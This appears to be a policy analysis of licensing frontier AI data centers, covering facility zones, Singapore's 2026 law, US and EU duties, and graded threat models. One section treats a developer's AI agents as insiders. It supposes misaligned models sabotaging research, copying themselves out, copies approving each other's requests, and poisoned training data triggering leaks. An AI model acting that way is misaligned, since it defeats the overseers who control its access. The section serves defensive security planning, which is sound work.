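# Physical, cyber and personnel security standards for licensing frontier compute facilities

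## What a license would protect and which rules exist now

A frontier compute facility is a data center large enough to train or run the most capable AI models. Training produces model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. One proposal in AI governance is to license the largest AI data centers, as governments already license nuclear plants, banks and telephone networks. A company (the licensee) could operate one only while its buildings, networks, chips and staff met set conditions, and it would answer to a regulator for meeting them. As of December 2026, no government appears to have created such a license specifically for AI facilities, though Singapore has passed a law that comes close in form.

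### Inside the facility

Much of the vocabulary for these places comes from scientific supercomputing. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-239), adapts an older map of supercomputers and divides the computing environment into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management.

The computing zone holds the accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as GPUs and Google's TPUs. No single chip can train a frontier model, so engineers connect several within a rack over a very fast link, such as Nvidia's NVLink, and then connect the racks over a second high-speed network, such as InfiniBand. Tens of thousands of chips work as one machine. During training they constantly exchange partial results, and the weights sit in high-bandwidth memory packaged beside each chip. Guo and Tomlinson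 warn that the speed and complexity of these clusters make it harder to log activity and spot anomalies as they happen.

The storage zone holds training data, finished models and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training so that work can resume after a failure. Hardware at this density fails daily, sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that has gone on for weeks. A long run therefore leaves many checkpoints on disk, and the later ones are nearly as good as the final model. A license condition that covered only "the model" would miss most of these copies.

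Everything that enters or leaves passes through the access zone. Users' requests arrive at a gateway, which routes them to the right servers. Separate data transfer nodes move bulk data between outside storage and the cluster, and some high-security operators limit how fast data can pass through them.

Administrators control every machine in the cluster through the systems and separate networks of the management zone, often called the management plane. These systems also handle scheduling, user identities, logs and security monitoring. The management plane connects to each server through its baseboard management controller (BMC), a small processor that operates below the operating system. The BMC can restart and reconfigure the server, install firmware and control how the machine boots. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. An intruder who controlled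 the BMCs could take over the machines without finding any flaw in the AI software.

The four zones exclude power and cooling, which Guo and Tomlinson leave to a separate effort, along with the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and personnel. Industrial control systems run the power and cooling, and an attacker who reached those systems could shut down the computing without touching a server. A licensing authority would have to cover all of these areas together, since a thief might break into the building rather than the network.

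The drafter has to decide where a facility ends, because some companies now train one model across several sites. Microsoft, for instance, links data centers over dedicated fiber so that they can work on the same model in near real time. The fiber carries highly sensitive traffic outside the sites' physical perimeters.

### What is worth protecting

Most discussions start with secrecy, and the weights are the obvious target because they put the whole result of a training run in a file. The training recipe, the choice of data, the code and the record of what failed are also worth stealing, but this know-how is harder to guard at the facility because much of it is on office laptops and in people's heads. A facility license would also do little against distillation, in which an outsider sends a model huge numbers of ordinary queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. The outsider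 doesn't need to get inside the facility, though gateway monitoring can catch some distillation.

The integrity of training runs gets less attention and may deserve more. Someone who corrupts the training data or alters the weights can damage a model or change its behavior while it still appears to work. Accidental hardware faults make this tampering hard to detect. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong arithmetic result without raising an error. An operator used to such faults could easily mistake sabotage for a hardware fault.

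Continued operation matters most to customers, and regulators of ordinary data centers have mostly focused on it. Measures that support it can make secrets harder to protect. Keeping spare checkpoints in several places speeds recovery after a failure but gives a thief more copies to look for. Remote administration helps staff keep a cluster running at any hour but gives attackers another way in. Rules borrowed from uptime and disaster recovery standards are therefore less useful for secrecy than for continuity.

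### An example facility

A hypothetical facility has 100,000 accelerators and a power supply of 200 megawatts (MW), or 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. Three companies share the facility. A building owner supplies the shell, power and cooling. A cloud provider owns and runs the machines. One AI developer, the tenant, trains its model on them and serves it to users.

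The model has one trillion parameters (individual weights), and the developer stores each in two bytes, so the weights take up 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes (TB). Training checkpoints are usually several times larger because they also hold working values that the training software needs to resume, but a thief can do without those. Although the machines that produced the weights fill a building, the weights themselves fit on one ordinary pocket-sized drive.

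One thousand people hold badges for the site. Sixty are privileged staff, whose access could let them copy weights, alter systems or disable safeguards. The other 940, including guards, electricians and cleaners, may stand next to the machines but cannot log in to them.

### What a license adds to ordinary law

Ordinary law deals with most security failures after they happen. Breaking into computers and stealing trade secrets are crimes, and a customer can sue a careless supplier. The delay is a serious weakness for model weights, because a court cannot recall every copy of a stolen file, and a thief who works for a foreign state will probably never appear in court.

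Under a licensing regime, an operator needs permission to run a facility, and that permission depends on duties that the regulator can verify in advance and continue to verify afterward. For example, the Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), as introduced, makes it an offense to provide a major data center or cloud service without a license. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which is the regulator, may refuse an applicant on national security grounds and must refuse one that fails the regulator's operational requirements. It can attach conditions to every license, to a class of licensees or to a single company, and it can change them later if it gives the licensee at least 28 days to object. It can also order an audit by an auditor it chooses and, as a last resort, suspend or revoke the license.

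A statutory duty backed by audits and fines could achieve part of this without a permit. A permit adds leverage before the cluster goes live, when an idle building full of expensive chips gives its owner a strong reason to finish the security work. For the same reason, a slow regulator would be very costly. The Straits Times reports in *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* that two members of Singapore's parliament raised a version of this worry, asking whether the new requirements might drive investment to regional rivals.

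Under the bill as introduced, a company that operates without a license faces a fine of up to S$100,000, plus up to S$10,000 for each day it continues after conviction. These amounts are negligible for the owner of a 200 MW AI facility. Companies that already hold a license face heavier penalties. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* gives a maximum for most breaches of S$1 million or 10 percent of annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A frontier license built on this model would need a much larger penalty for companies that never apply.

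### Singapore's law and its limits

Parliament passed the bill on October 7, 2026. It is expected to take effect in 2027, according to *陈杰豪：数据中心不求容量越多越好 重在创造更大价值* in the Chinese-language daily Lianhe Zaobao. The bill creates two licenses. One covers energy efficiency and applies to data centers of 3 MW or more. The other covers security and resilience and applies to data centers of 10 MW or more that serve other companies, and to cloud providers that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Holders of the security license must put in place the physical and cyber security measures that the regulator prescribes.

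Singapore now has a statute for licensing large data centers on security terms, though it has not yet taken effect in practice. It is unclear whether the law would protect a frontier model, and nobody has published the detailed measures. w.media, in *Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill introduces S$1 million fine under new licensing regime*, reports that officials will base them on advisory guidelines from February 2025, which deal with fire, flood, malware, ransomware and supply-chain attacks. Ministers defended the bill mainly by arguing that one outage can take down many businesses at once. However, the law defines "loss or impairment" of a service to include loss of the confidentiality or integrity of data, which would give a regulator a legal basis for adding weight protection to the codes of practice.

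The larger gap is in who needs the security license. Singapore's Parliament excluded data centers that a company uses only for itself, unless it uses them to sell cloud computing to unrelated customers. In the example facility, the building owner would need a license because it hosts another company's machines. If the AI developer owned everything and only trained its own models there, it would not need one, although the weights would be just as valuable.

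Scale differs too. Singapore's roughly 70 data centers together have a little over 1.6 gigawatts of capacity, so the example facility alone would equal about an eighth of the national total. A 10 MW threshold covers about two-thirds of the country's existing centers, which suits a law about dependence on cloud services. A frontier license would need a far higher threshold, or one based on the number of accelerators.

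Elsewhere, governments either license facilities without setting frontier security conditions or impose security duties without requiring a license. Oman is an example of the first approach. LexisNexis' *Oman* (2026) summarizes a bylaw for cloud services and data centers that sets eligibility rules, fees and a three-year license term. In Britain, a cyber security and resilience bill would place duties on data center operators. The bill was not yet law when Gowling WLG, a law firm, advised operators to prepare for it, and its requirements concerned the operators' own networks and systems. Export licenses for advanced chips can carry security conditions for the sites that receive the chips, but these licenses govern the sale of the hardware.

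### American and European duties on developers

The federal approach in the United States is mostly voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 requires agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

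Opponents of a facility license may cite that clause, but it concerns models and does not mention data centers. It limits only how agencies may interpret section 3, and an executive order cannot stop Congress from passing a statute. The clause also provides no legal basis for a facility license. According to a legal survey on Mondaq, NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from the same month, calls for high-security computing facilities, but for the national security agencies' own use.

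Three states have gone further than the federal government, with laws aimed mainly at developers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 1, 2027) and Illinois's SB 315 cover models based on how much computing power was used to train them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. SB 315 also requires yearly independent audits. In the example facility, these duties would fall on the developer. The building owner, who controls the doors, and the cloud provider, who controls the management plane, would have no duties under these laws unless they trained a frontier model of their own.

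The European Union comes nearest to a legal duty to protect weights. Its AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to secure both the model and the model's physical infrastructure. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers one way to comply. A developer that signs it first sets a security goal, which names the attackers it intends to keep out; outside groups below the level of a state and insiders are the minimum. It then adopts measures to match and keeps them up until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The measures for unreleased weights include:

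- a register of every device and location that holds them
- encryption in storage and in transit
- tight limits on who and what can reach them, with monitoring
- restricted physical access to data centers
- background checks on people who could obtain access

A signatory may use other measures that achieve the same objectives, and the commitment stops applying to a model weaker than one anyone can already download.

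According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, developers may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026. The list of measures is a useful start for a licensing authority, but nobody has to approve the security before the cluster goes live. The duty also applies to the building only through the developer, who in the example facility would have to obtain guards, locks and staff checks by contract from two other companies.

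### Prospects in the new Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That makes AI legislation more likely, although President Trump can still veto it. The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Bills about data centers themselves have dealt with electricity and the environment. The Senate voted 62 to 33 for one that would make centers above 20 MW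 pay more of the grid's costs (TechRadar, *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*), and another would require yearly environmental reports from centers above 50 MW (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory*, 2026). Lawmakers are evidently willing to base a facility's federal duties on its size, and a sponsor could write security duties the same way. Any of these bills that has not become law when the old Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

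## Defining the attacker the facility must withstand

The drafters of a frontier license will have to decide whom the facility must keep out before deciding how. A fence and a night guard may be enough to stop burglars, but they do nothing against a foreign intelligence service that works without coming near the building. Nuclear regulators use a design basis threat, which is a written description of the attacker a facility must be able to withstand. The licensee plans its guards, barriers and computer defenses around that attacker, and inspectors judge the plan against the same description. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*, US regulations have contained a design basis threat since 1979, and licensees must defend against it "with high assurance."

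### The nuclear rule

The rule is section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). The current text, in eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes attackers who may come as one group through one entrance, several groups through several entrances, or scattered individuals. They have military skills, are willing to die, and know the plant well enough to find the equipment that matters. They carry silenced automatic weapons, explosives and incapacitating agents, and they arrive by land or water. Someone inside helps them, either by passing on information or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. The rule then adds an internal threat, a vehicle bomb on land, another on water, and "a cyber attack," which it does not describe further. A rule for AI facilities would need to describe cyber attacks in detail and physical assault only briefly.

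The list appears twice in almost the same words, once for sabotage and once for theft of nuclear material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally applies the sabotage threat to power reactors and to the fuel plants that hold the most sensitive material, but it applies the theft threat only to those fuel plants. An AI license could make the same distinction. A thief at the example facility has to get 2 terabytes out, so a tight limit on outgoing data can prevent the theft even after a break-in. That limit would not stop a saboteur, who only has to get in and change something. The choice of threat also affects construction. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force, is based on the US building rules for intelligence facilities. The rules that apply would depend on whether the owner fears only theft of weights and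 encryption keys or also fears sabotage.

The public text of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) rule doesn't specify the number of attackers, bomb size or exact weapons. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC's notice of the final rule, explains that these details are in separate "adversary characteristics documents," which only cleared people with a need to know may read. The NRC can revise these documents without amending the rule, as long as the changes fit the rule's wording. Every three years, plants must demonstrate their defenses in mock attacks (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

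The NRC describes a design basis threat as the set of attacker features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend." It is not a forecast of the worst possible attack. Defining it is partly an intelligence judgment and partly a decision about how much of the nation's defense a company should be responsible for.

### The exemption for enemy states

Another nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.13, makes part of that decision explicit. It exempts reactor license applicants from designing against attacks and destructive acts by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (FindLaw, *§ 10.50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*). The rule dates from a time when officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission repeated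 the exemption for newer kinds of license in *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts* (2007). The reasoning is easy to accept for a reactor, since an electric utility cannot provide its own military defense.

For model weights, the exemption would exclude the most important attacker. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from a policy institute that consulted 21 security experts, identifies China and Russia as likely to try to steal from AI data centers or sabotage the systems in them. The nuclear wording also fits espionage badly, because copying a file destroys nothing and "enemy" is an awkward word for a country with which the United States is at peace. This ambiguity could lead to years of legal dispute over whether the exemption applied.

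In practice, the state isn't in a position to defend a compute facility from foreign intelligence services. An air force can intercept a bomber without the utility's help, but no army guards the cloud provider's management plane, and if the provider doesn't defend it, probably nobody will. IAPS adds that companies tend to underinvest in security because they don't bear the full cost of a breach. But it concedes that foreign actors frequently get into high-security government systems. No licensee could honestly promise to meet a duty to defeat every operation by every state.

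A better boundary would depend on the means of attack instead of the attacker's nationality. Whoever the attacker was, the licensee would have to withstand spying and hacking up to a stated level of resources, and the state would be responsible for defending against military force. The US research organization RAND (2024) catalogs ways to steal model weights, and drafters can build on its list, which includes an armed break-in and a military takeover as separate methods.

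### Grading attackers by resources

RAND also supplies the usual scale for attackers' resources. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reprints the definitions and extends them from model weights to research know-how. The resource figures in the definitions describe a single operation, not everything an organization owns.

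| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; for insiders, access | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees |
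| OC4 | 100, across several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Each class includes the abilities of those below it. Insiders have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but they are also in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5. Thiergart and colleagues adopt the OC5 figures as their threat model and require protection for the secrecy, integrity and availability of the most capable models.

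The dollar figures can mislead, and a regulator who considered only the cost of a break-in would underestimate the threat. An OC4 budget works out at $100,000 per person for the year, which might barely cover salaries, so most of the advantage must come from tools and access that the state has already paid for. In discussing estimates based on the price of an attack, RAND notes that a state reuses its capabilities, so one more operation costs it much less than developing them did.

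*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) grades attackers' money separately from the infrastructure they control. It bases its tiers on the cost of real operations, from $75 for the stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010 to about $69 million, in 2026 dollars, for the sarin program of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. The cult spent several times the OC4 budget but lacked a state's ability to intercept communications or protect its agents from arrest. A threat statement should therefore specify both money and infrastructure.

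The evidence is weakest for the most capable attackers, who matter most in licensing a frontier facility. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. RAND suspects its estimates are too low, since the most advanced operations usually go undiscovered for years and the public never hears about most of them.

### A sample threat statement

The statement below covers both theft and sabotage at the example facility. A confidential annex would give the size of the armed group and how many minutes the building must delay it.

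| Attacker | The licensee must | The state must |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder: a small, trained, armed group using several entrances, vehicles, explosives and one inside helper | Defeat burglary and impersonation; detect and delay an armed group, and keep the weights unreadable throughout | Defeat the armed group within the delay time, and any military force |
| Insider: any one badge holder, acting alone or for an outsider | Defeat: no one person can copy weights, alter a training run or disable safeguards | Check records that a private employer cannot see |
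| Remote attacker: 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's infrastructure (OC4) | Defeat | Share intelligence; help against an OC5 operation |
| Supply-chain attacker: OC4 resources, tampering with chips, firmware, power or cooling equipment before delivery, or with software updates | Defeat tampering that testing can reveal; keep one bad component from exposing the weights | Warn of suspect suppliers and investigate them abroad |
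| Attack from the air: armed drones, missiles or aircraft | Limit the damage and keep a recoverable copy of the weights elsewhere | Defeat |

The entry for intruders requires less of private guards than the nuclear rule does. Attackers who reach a reactor's vital equipment may release radiation, whereas those who reach the example facility's racks can wreck very expensive machines but gain little if the weights stay encrypted. It seems reasonable to rely on the police or the army to fight intruders, provided they can arrive in time. They may not be able to at a remote site, where the licensee would then need its own armed guards.

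For insiders, the important threshold is one person acting alone. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights stops a lone insider but fails if both approvers collude. The facility's 60 privileged staff make 1,770 possible pairs. A regulator worried about collusion would have to require the facility to withstand any two insiders, and accept much heavier controls.

OC4 is a provisional choice for the remote attacker. Thiergart and colleagues' task force aims to make protection against OC5 operations possible by 2028 or 2029, so a license that required it now would probably be impossible to satisfy. The task force also leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough against an OC5 attacker without government help, which is why the insider row includes a duty for the state.

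Nuclear practice supports the split for attacks from the air. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a citizens' group, petitioned the NRC to require shields that could stop a jumbo jet. When it proposed its revised rule, the NRC said airport and airline security were the better protection, and the final rule lists no attack from the air. A 2009 rule still required reactor operators to prepare procedures for specific aircraft threats and plans for limiting fires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

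All of this assumes that the state is willing and able to do its share. RAND warns that companies will find weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organizations on their own soil. In such a country, the state responsible for the third column of the table might itself try to steal the weights.

### The drone strikes in the Gulf

In early March 2026, drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AP notes that data centers' guards, fences and cameras are there to keep out intruders, not missiles. No plausible license condition would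 have let AWS stop the drones, so the sample puts the duty to stop them in the right column.

The strikes also support basing the boundary on the attacker's means rather than the attacker's identity. AP attributed them to Iran, but the company did not name an attacker, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. If a rule had exempted licensees from attacks by enemy states, the parties would have had to settle who sent the drones before they knew their own responsibilities. The sample's entry applies to any armed drone, regardless of who sent it.

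The licensee's side of that entry holds up less well. AWS groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three separate zones within 100 kilometers of one another, so that the others can take over when one fails. The strikes impaired two of the UAE region's three zones at once. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that in September the company gave up on restarting one site in the UAE and several in Bahrain. Amazon's March statement had mentioned damage at only one site in Bahrain. Most customers of the UAE region had already recovered by using backups or copying data that was still accessible. Data held only in the Bahrain region was lost.

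"Elsewhere" in the sample is therefore too vague. It should mean outside the area that one military campaign is likely to reach, which for a facility in the Gulf would mean another part of the world. An encrypted copy of the weights costs little to store, though no backup can replace 100,000 accelerators. The entry should also require that the weights stay unreadable in the days after a strike, when walls may be open and emergency crews are walking among the racks.

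### AI-driven intrusion

RAND classifies attackers by people, months and dollars, assuming that skilled work needs skilled workers. An attacker who can rent enough computing to run a capable hacking model needs fewer skilled workers. A group of ten might then do work that RAND would have expected from a hundred, and a regulator relying on an intelligence report of the group's size would underestimate the threat. RAND cautioned in 2024 that its feasibility scores described the present and that some could change substantially. The sample's remote attacker should therefore be anyone able to do what 100 specialists could do in a year, whether people or software do the work. Money remains a useful measure because it buys computing as well as staff.

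Software may also do in weeks the network probing that would take a human team a year. Defenders would then have less time to notice, so a license that set a deadline for detecting intruders would have to shorten it.

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, is meant to stop the attacker class of the same number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the definitions require only that a level "likely" thwart the attacker, without giving a probability. This omission matters more when attempts are cheap, because attackers can make more of them. If a facility stops 99 of every 100 attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. For a hundred attempts it is 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because a defense that stopped one will often stop the next, so the true figures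 would probably be lower. Even so, a regulator should set the standard for a year of attempts rather than a single one.

### The developer's own agents as insiders

The sample's insider is a person with authorized access. The developer may also run AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks, and give them access to code, training runs or the cluster's controls. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as "a distinct form of insider threat." They expect defenses against state attackers to cover much of this threat, but their draft contains no measures specific to it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe two less dramatic ways a model could expose information. A coding assistant with broad access might show restricted material to an employee who has no right to see it, and an outsider might poison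 training data so that a trigger later makes the model leak secrets.

RAND groups insiders with OC3 because they have valuable access but much less expertise than a professional hacking team. This reasoning is weaker for AI agents, because a frontier model with privileged access may have both. Background checks and the threat of prison, which restrain human staff, don't apply to a model in any obvious way.

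As written, the sample fails this test because a software agent has no badge. The insider entry should cover any agent whose access would make a human employee privileged. It should also treat all agents running on the same model as one insider. Otherwise, two copies could satisfy the two-person rule by approving each other's requests, even though whatever had corrupted one would probably have corrupted the other. The weights are at particular risk because the agent may run on the machines that hold them.

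### Secrecy, industry pressure and age

Critics of the nuclear model complain that outsiders cannot judge a standard whose key numbers are secret. The NRC responded by publishing the attacker's general attributes for comment, and it received 919 comments. Several commenters argued that plants should prepare for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The agency replied that official reports disagreed on whether that had been one attack or four, and that it had done its own statistical analysis. The number it chose remained secret. An AI regulator has less to hide because RAND has published team sizes and budgets for every class of attacker. Only details that would help someone plan a break-in, such as delay times and guard numbers, need to stay confidential.

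Auditors can check the secret part. The best example is *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report also bears on the charge that industry bargains such standards down. GAO compared the threat the NRC adopted in its revision after 2001 with the one the NRC's threat assessment staff had first recommended. The number of attackers generally matched, but other important elements did not. The staff had changed some recommendations after hearing from the nuclear industry, among others, and the industry had objected to certain weapons. NRC officials said that further analysis of intelligence explained the changes. GAO concluded that the process "created the appearance" that the NRC had based the changes on what industry could feasibly defend against rather than on what the threat required.

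Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told a House subcommittee that the review detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence." That goes further than GAO's finding, which was about the appearance of influence. The agency nonetheless changed its procedure. According to GAO's later record, its threat staff would give senior management an initial assessment before collecting industry feedback, and another branch would be the first to evaluate that feedback. GAO also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for approving changes.

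An AI regulator would need both reforms, because much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies it would license. Fourteen of RAND's 32 interviewees worked for frontier AI companies. Industry can fairly raise feasibility, but it should affect who must defeat an attacker, not whether the attacker appears in the statement. If licensees show that they cannot stop an attacker, the regulator should list that attacker as the state's responsibility, for which a minister has to answer.

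The remaining objection is that a fixed description of the attacker goes out of date. The NRC has reviewed the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies since 1979, and it can update the confidential documents quickly. Larger changes have taken longer: the agency ordered plants to meet a tougher threat nineteen months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and put it into a general rule five and a half years after them. AI-driven hacking could advance faster than either timetable allows, but operators can't rebuild walls every year. A drafter could keep the entries on intruders and air attacks unchanged for several years, so that builders can rely on them, and have the regulator review the remote, supply-chain and insider entries at least every six months.

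## Graded security levels and which facility must meet which

Most proposals for frontier AI use RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to translate a description of the attacker into security measures for an operator to implement. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

### What each level adds

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
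| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; regular software updates; a log of who used sensitive files; the ordinary physical security of a cloud data center |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers and untargeted attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption keys in a dedicated management system; guards and visitor logs; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage for weights; staff access only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people for sensitive actions; sweeps for hidden devices |
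| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable to the machine's operator during processing; no personal devices near the machines |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; mathematical proof that key hardware works as designed; very few permitted suppliers |

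RAND also raises the number of independent layers of defense, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The biggest step for a licensing authority is from SL3 to SL4. An operator can reach SL3 largely by changing software, staff rules and daily practice. RAND's requirements for SL4 don't rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, so the operator has to build the limits into specialized hardware and may have to change the data center's setup.

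The definition of SL5 requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop its attackers, an even weaker standard than the "likely" used for the lower levels. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private companies cannot provide some of what SL5 needs, such as counterintelligence against foreign infiltrators.

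### How RAND derived the levels

RAND's team listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing an employee, and looked for a real case of each. Experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with roughly SL1 defenses.

RAND used the scores to place most measures, putting the defense against a method in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. For example, eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that wants only SL3 can ignore them. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defenses.

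The scores are rough, since most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND calls each score a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must limit access to the weights to a few tens of people at most. The example facility's 60 privileged staff would probably exceed that limit.

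RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to correct them. The lists also cover only theft, so they omit methods such as poisoning the training data, which are of little use to a thief. A regulator can reasonably use the levels to state how much protection it wants, but copying the lists into a license would be a mistake.

The license should include RAND's warning that extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route. If the example facility protected its main storage at SL4 but kept a backup of the weights at SL2, the weights would have only SL2 protection.

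### Newer standards

Thiergart and colleagues have begun to turn SL5 into requirements an assessor could check. Version 0.1 of their standard, published in March 2026 and updated in June, has 43 controls in 10 families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, meaning a list of changes and additions to the US government's general catalog of security controls. For now it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as construction, chip procurement and a vetting program for staff. An operator that met all 43 controls would still fall short of SL5, which also requires most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

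A standard for SL3 may be more immediately useful, because developers are closer to that level. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented one at a NIST workshop on July 22, 2026, in the same session as Thiergart's talk on SL5 (workshop program, NIST 2026). The workshop was part of NIST's own effort to develop standards for secure AI data centers (*Securing AI Data Center*, NIST 2026). RAND doesn't appear to have published the text of the standard, so a drafter can't yet refer to it in a license.

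In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to obtain algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model, and added five security levels for protecting them. A developer first needs a suitable level for its weights and then adds measures, mainly to limit how much any one person knows. The two levels can differ, so a developer might choose SL4 for its weights and the second level for its insights. The top insight levels may restrict researchers' travel and communication, which would be hard to enforce through a facility license. A facility license should probably cover only the know-how kept on site, such as training code.

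### Four ways to assign a level

The regulator also needs a rule for which facility must meet which level. Singapore's law bases this on the size of the facility, which for AI would mean installed compute (the number and power of the chips). California's SB 53 uses training compute and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. OpenAI's safety framework uses the capabilities a model shows in tests. A rule could also cover any place that holds a copy of the weights. The EU code's register of every device that holds unreleased weights comes close to this.

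These rules give different results for the example facility. If each of its 100,000 accelerators sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they perform 10²⁰ a second, and a training run that uses all of them passes 10²⁶ operations after a million seconds, or about 12 days. The example also assumes that the installed-compute threshold is 50,000 accelerators, and that the training-compute and capability rules apply to any site that trains or runs the model. The possession rule covers every finished or partial copy of the model from a run that the developer expects to exceed 10²⁶ operations.

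| Does the strict level apply? | Installed compute | Training compute | Tested capability | Possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building is under construction and has no tenant | Yes, from the plans | No | No | No |
| Day 5 of training | Yes | No | Only if someone has tested a checkpoint | Yes |
| Training ends, and tests find no dangerous skill | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A later test finds serious hacking skill | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
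| The developer also runs this model on 16 accelerators elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A storage site holds the backup copy | No | No | No | Yes |
| The tenant erases the weights and leaves, and small customers rent the machines | Yes | No | No | No |

Installed compute is the only one of the four criteria that can be applied before construction, and it is easy to check against building plans and power contracts. But it misses small sites that can hold a full copy of the weights. Sixteen accelerators with 192 GB of memory each hold about 3 TB, more than enough for the 2 TB of weights, so a thief would have reason to target a site like that instead of the guarded 200 MW one.

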